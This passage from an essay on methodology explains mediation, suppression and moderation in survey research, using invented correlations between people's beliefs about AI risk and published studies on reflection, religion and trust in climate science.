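The *indirect effect* is X's effect on M multiplied by M's effect on Y. The *direct effect* is the effect of X that remains in the third regression. Mediation is "full" if the direct effect is zero and "partial" if it isn't. In practice, researchers usually claim full mediation if the direct effect is no longer statistically significant.

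A researcher might apply the same rule to the correlation between two cruxes before and after controlling for a trait. The table shows what she would conclude in three invented studies.

| People | Correlation before | Correlation after | Explained share | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .40 (p = .004) | .25 (p = .08) | 50% | Full |
| 111 | .40 (p < .001) | .25 (p = .008) | 50% | Partial |
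| 100 | .20 (p = .046) | .18 (p = .07) | 11% | Full |

The first two studies found the same correlations, but the smaller study's result gets the more impressive label. In the third study, a trait that correlates only .15 with each crux counts as "fully" explaining the link between them, because the original correlation was barely significant and almost any adjustment would make it nonsignificant.

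Researchers usually call mediation complete when the direct effect isn't significant. Preacher and Kelley, in *Effect Size Measures for Mediation Models*, object that this treats a lack of evidence for a direct effect as evidence that there is none, and so rewards researchers for using small samples. In their example, 432 high-school students reported how much they valued achievement, how wrong they considered deviant behaviour and how often they engaged in it. The direct effect of valuing achievement wasn't significant (p = .25), so the mediation would count as complete. Yet disapproval of deviance accounted for only 73% of the total effect, with an interval from 46% to 136%.

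A "full" result doesn't rule out other explanations either. *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, by Rucker, Preacher and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people liked a proposal less after listing ten points in its favour than after listing two. Listing ten was harder, which made people less confident in their points. With confidence held fixed, the effect on attitudes was no longer significant (its p-value rose from .03 to .36), so by the usual rule confidence explained the whole effect. But the people asked for ten points also thought of more objections, and the indirect effect through these objections was larger than the one through confidence. Similarly, a second trait could help explain a crux correlation that one trait seems to explain fully.

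The labels remain popular despite these problems. Rucker and colleagues examined articles with mediation tests published in two leading social psychology journals from 2005 to 2009, and found the labels in more than a third of them. *Substantial parallel mediation contribution by cognitive domains*, a study of fitness and school achievement in adolescents, uses the labels mainly to help ordinary readers, though it acknowledges that methodologists discourage them.

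### When the effects have opposite signs

The words "full" and "partial" also imply that the indirect effect is a portion of the total. This makes sense only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. If the indirect effect is .30 and the direct effect is −.20, the total is .10, so the indirect effect is three times as large as the total.

*Reconsidering Baron and Kenny* (Zhao, Lynch and Chen, 2010) distinguishes complementary mediation, in which the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, from competitive mediation, in which they have opposite signs. In its example, advertising makes shoppers consider more products and so pay more attention to price, but it also makes the products seem more different from one another, which makes shoppers pay less attention to price. If the two effects are about equal, advertising will seem to have no effect on price sensitivity, and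 a researcher following Baron and Kenny would stop at the second regression.

The same thing can happen with cruxes. Suppose crux A is trust in the off switch and crux B is the belief that AGI is a long way off. Both are reassuring, and they correlate at .40. Technology optimists trust the off switch more, so r(TA) is .30, but they also expect AGI sooner, so r(TB) is −.20. The product is −.06, and the partial correlation is

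[.40 − (−.06)] ÷ √[(1 − .30²) × (1 − (−.20)²)] = .46 ÷ .93 = about .49

This is *suppression*, which also arose with the forecasts of growth and catastrophe. Optimism raises one forecast and lowers the other, so the two are more closely linked among equally optimistic people than in the whole sample, and the explained share is negative (−15%). Calling this result "no mediation" would miss that optimism affects both forecasts.

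A rise in the partial correlation isn't enough to identify suppression, because the correction for spread can also raise it. The researcher should check the sign of the product of the trait's correlations with the two cruxes, and should keep uncorrelated pairs of cruxes in the analysis. If optimism correlated .50 with one crux and −.40 with another, and the cruxes were uncorrelated with each other, their partial correlation controlling for optimism would be about .25.

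### What can leave a correlation behind

Zhao and colleagues describe the direct effect as the unexplained part of a relationship. They think it often comes from mediators the researcher left out, and sometimes from measurement error. The correlation that remains between two cruxes after adjusting for a trait is also unexplained, and it has at least five possible sources.

| Source | Example | Possible check |
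|---|---|---|
| Inference between the cruxes | People expect AIs to have no goals and conclude that the off switch will work | Compare related and unrelated pairs of cruxes |
| An unmeasured disposition | People who trust institutions believe companies' assurances about both control and risk | Measure more traits |
| Shared sources or a community | People pick up both views from the same podcast or colleagues | Ask where they first heard each view |
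| Response habits | Some people agree with almost any statement | Reverse half the statements |
| Error in the trait score | People with equal scores differ in actual optimism | Correct for reliability |

The remainder alone doesn't support the inference account because, as the worked example showed, either an inference between the cruxes or a hidden cause can fit the same correlations exactly. In that example, an unmeasured disposition unrelated to optimism would need to correlate only about .45 with each crux to produce the whole remainder of .20.

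The sign of the remainder narrows the search for other influences on the two answers. Zhao and colleagues advise researchers who find a positive direct effect to look first for an omitted mediator with a positive effect. Similarly, a positive remainder means that at least one remaining influence makes the two answers go together, even if others have the opposite effect.

Even a trait that explains the entire correlation supports the shared-disposition account only if the trait measure contains nothing about AI and no confounder is responsible for the result. Suppose an "optimism" scale actually measures the belief that people will be able to control advanced machines. Respondents reason from this belief to both cruxes, and the scale correlates .63 with each. The product of these two correlations is .40, which equals the correlation between the cruxes, so the scale explains all of it. But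 the scale measures a third belief about AI, and the correlation between the cruxes comes entirely from inference.

### Comparing related and unrelated pairs

A researcher can get stronger evidence by looking at which correlations remain after controlling for thinking styles and personality. If people reason from one crux to another, these correlations should be largest where one belief is a good reason for the other. If a single shared disposition produced them, they should be no larger for logically related beliefs than for other pairs.

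To test this, she needs to measure how strongly each crux bears on each of the others. She could ask a dozen judges, none of whom answers the main survey, to imagine a reasonable person who learns that one statement is true. The judges rate how much this should change the person's view of another statement, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (it nearly settles the matter). They rate each pair in both directions, because an inference may be much stronger one way than the other. She then averages the ratings. The judges should come from both sides of the debate and should not see the survey's correlations.

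The next table uses invented numbers for four reassuring beliefs: that future AIs will be tools without goals, that the off switch will work, that AGI is far off, and that existing methods can't produce it. The trait, wariness of long theoretical arguments, correlates .50 with the beliefs that AIs will be tools and that AGI is far off, and .40 with the other two.

| Pair of beliefs (all numbers invented) | Judges' rating | Trait's contribution | Remainder, survey 1 | Remainder, survey 2 |
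|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and off switch | 8 | .20 | .25 | .09 |
| AGI far off and methods inadequate | 9 | .20 | .30 | .09 |
| Tools and AGI far off | 2 | .25 | .02 | .11 |
| Tools and methods inadequate | 2 | .20 | .01 | .09 |
| Off switch and AGI far off | 1 | .20 | .02 | .09 |
| Off switch and methods inadequate | 1 | .16 | .01 | .07 |

In survey 1, the average remainder is about .28 for the two related pairs and .02 for the other four. Wariness accounts for nearly all of the correlation between unrelated beliefs, but something else also links the related ones, as the inference account predicts. Analyzing only the first pair would have shown that wariness explains 44% of the correlation, but not that related and unrelated pairs differ.

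In survey 2, the average remainder is .09 for both kinds of pair. The remainders vary with the trait's contribution rather than the judges' ratings, as expected if a single disposition were measured with a noisy scale. If the scale's reliability were .70, correcting for measurement error would reduce all six remainders to about zero.

The researcher can't treat the pairs as independent observations, because each crux appears in several of them. She can instead shuffle the cruxes' names in the table of ratings and count how often the shuffled ratings match the remainders as well as the real ones do. Four cruxes are too few for this test, since there are only three ways to divide four things into two pairs, and a random shuffle would produce the right one a third of the time. Field's nine statements, by contrast, can be arranged in 362,880 ways.

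Even a clear pattern like the one in survey 1 could have other causes:

- The two statements may overlap in meaning. Someone who says AGI is far off may already mean that existing methods can't produce it, so the second answer partly repeats the first.
- A narrow disposition may affect only one group of cruxes. For example, people who have seen many software projects overrun may doubt both short timelines and current methods.
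- People may learn an argument as a package. Someone who reads an essay arguing that goals would make AIs resist being switched off can adopt both conclusions without working through the reasoning.
- The judges may know which opinions usually go together and rate those pairs as related, in which case their ratings would predict the correlations whatever caused them.
- Related questions may have appeared next to each other in the survey, encouraging people to give consistent answers.

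Randomizing the question order removes the last problem, and using judges who are good at assessing arguments but haven't followed the AI debate reduces the one before it. The first three are harder to deal with. It would help to include pairs of beliefs that are logically related but rarely discussed together, and pairs that the same communities accept even though neither belief supports the other. Remainders should be larger for the first kind if people infer one belief from another, and larger for the second if they learn both from their community. Repeated surveys and persuasion experiments would provide further evidence.

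The pattern could also fail to appear even if people do reason from one crux to another. Judges describe what a reasonable person should infer, but respondents may never have noticed the connection. Someone who first thinks about off switches when a survey asks about them has had little time to work out what their answer implies.

### When a trait changes how closely beliefs connect

So far, the trait has mattered mainly by pushing people towards particular answers. It can also act as a *moderator*, a variable that changes how strongly two others are related. Need for cognition would do this if people who enjoy thinking drew more inferences between cruxes. Reflection could work in the same way.

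Suppose two cruxes correlate at .20 among the less reflective half of a sample and .50 among the more reflective half, while the average answers are the same in both halves. In the whole sample, the cruxes correlate at about .35. Reflection is uncorrelated with either crux, so adjusting for it doesn't change that correlation, and its explained share is zero. A researcher would conclude that reflection is irrelevant, although the correlation is more than twice as strong in the more reflective half.

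Research on cognitive reflection and religion tests two models that make different predictions about moderation, meaning whether the effect of reflection depends on how religious a person is. The *dual-process model* assumes that religious beliefs come easily to people and that reflection can override them. It predicts that more reflective people will be less inclined to believe in God and less inclined to reject evolution, whether or not they are religious. The *expressive rationality model* holds that people use reflection to defend beliefs that are part of their social identity. It predicts that reflection will make religious people more confident in their religious beliefs, or at least weaken those beliefs less than it does in other people.

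Dan Kahan and Keith Stanovich reported a result in 2016 that fits the second model. Higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test went with less rejection of evolution among less religious people, but with more rejection among more religious people. Religiosity and rejection of evolution were therefore more closely connected among high scorers. An analysis that only adjusted for reflection could have missed this, because the two effects partly cancel out.

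A later preregistered survey compared 1,174 Americans, about half of them Christians and half atheists or agnostics. They completed the 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire, five reasoning problems and three visual puzzles. In both groups, more reflective people generally believed less strongly in God and rejected evolution less, as the dual-process model predicts. The 2016 study had found that more reflective religious people were more likely to reject evolution, but this survey did not. Most measures of reflection were, however, more strongly related to accepting evolution among non-believers than among believers. The evidence therefore favours the dual-process model overall, with some sign that identity changes the strength of the relationship.

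If the cruxes correlate more strongly among reflective people, one possible reason is that these people are better at inference. The religion research suggests they may instead be better at learning and defending their side's positions. The judges' ratings can help distinguish these explanations. Better inference should strengthen the correlations mainly between related cruxes, whereas taking sides should strengthen them between any cruxes that divide the two camps.

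The difference could also arise because more reflective people answer more carefully. Two cruxes might really correlate .50 in both halves. If the answers have a reliability of .50 among less reflective people and .80 among more reflective people, the observed correlations will then be .25 and .40. Asking several questions about each crux would let the researcher check this.

She also needs more people to detect moderation than to estimate a single correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .20 and .50 in two groups, she needs about 270 people in total. If the correlations are .30 and .45, she needs about 1,000 (calculated here).

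### A partial mediation in Croatia

Maglić's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Science Trust* gives a real example of partial mediation involving a thinking trait. Maglić tested whether open-minded people accept human-caused climate change partly because they trust science more. A panel company recruited 1,528 Croatian adults to match the population on sex, age and place of residence. They answered eight items on open-minded thinking, four on whether humans cause climate change, and one on whether they trusted science and scientists.

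Open-mindedness had a total standardized effect of .28 on acceptance, adjusted for religiosity, politics and demographic variables. Trust in science mediated .07 of this, or 25%. The direct effect made up 71%, and small, non-significant paths through trust in politics and the media made up the rest.

This 25% is the share of a trait's effect on one belief that runs through trust. The test of a shared disposition instead measures how much of the correlation between two attitudes the trait explains, which can also be estimated from Maglić's correlations. Trust in science and acceptance of human-caused climate change correlate at .30, and open-mindedness correlates .32 with the first and .26 with the second. The product of the last two correlations is .083, so open-mindedness explains about 28% of the link, which is close to the 25% only by coincidence. The partial correlation is .24. Both the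 28% and the .24 are calculated here, without the adjustments for background variables.

The data are consistent with open-mindedness increasing trust in science, which then increases acceptance of climate science, but Maglić measured everything in one survey and warns against causal conclusions. Accepting climate science may instead lead people to trust scientists, because scientists agree with them, and trusting science may lead people to describe themselves as open to evidence.

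The large direct effect may also be partly due to measurement error. The study used a single question to measure trust in both science and scientists, which Maglić notes may have added noise. In a simplified model with only the three main variables, 30% of the effect of open-mindedness goes through trust. If the trust question had a reliability of .60, correcting for measurement error would raise that share to about 54% (calculated here).

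Maglić's data also contain a likely case of suppression. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were almost uncorrelated with acceptance of human-caused climate change (r = .02). But more reflective people tended to be more open-minded (r = .38), and open-mindedness was associated with greater acceptance. With open-mindedness held fixed, the correlation between reflection and acceptance becomes about −.09 (calculated here). Maglić says this doesn't show that reflection itself reduces acceptance, and calls for further research on the possible suppression.

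The survey also shows why judges' ratings might predict correlations badly. Judges would probably say that scientific agreement that humans cause climate change is a strong reason to believe they do. Yet 88% of respondents agreed that humans are the main cause of global warming, and 63% thought scientists disagreed significantly about it. Acceptance and perceived agreement correlated at only .19. The single question about agreement may have been noisy, and Maglić suggests that some open-minded people regard disagreement as a normal part of science. Respondents may also have based their views on something other than what they thought scientists believed.

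### Whether the beliefs are justified

Suppose a well-designed study shows that technology optimism causes much of the correlation between reassuring beliefs about AI. The result would also apply to people who worry about AI, because low optimism would explain much of their worry. If they concluded that reassuring beliefs are merely a product of temperament, they would have to conclude the same about their own.

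A belief caused by a trait can still be true. If open-mindedness leads people in Croatia to accept that humans cause climate change, that is no reason to doubt climate science. Open-minded people look for evidence against their own views, which should usually make their beliefs more accurate. General suspicion might do the opposite, by making people reject good evidence along with bad. A researcher has to know whether a trait helps or hinders accuracy before deciding whether its influence on a belief should make anyone less confident in that belief.

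A researcher can study whether a thinking style leads to accurate judgments by using questions whose answers are known. In the proposed test of trust in long arguments, theory turns out to be right half the time, so she could check whether wary or trusting people gave more accurate probabilities. The results might not carry over to AI, because the arguments and available evidence are different. For example, optimism about technology might have helped people judge the safety of aircraft but might mislead them about systems that could pursue their own goals.

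The finding would matter most to anyone who counts agreement among beliefs as evidence. Someone may feel confident that AI is safe because she has reached reassuring conclusions about goals, off switches and timelines. Their agreement gives her some reason to trust her judgement if she reached each one independently, but much less if optimism made all three more attractive. In that case she should check the argument for each conclusion separately, though any of those arguments could still be sound.
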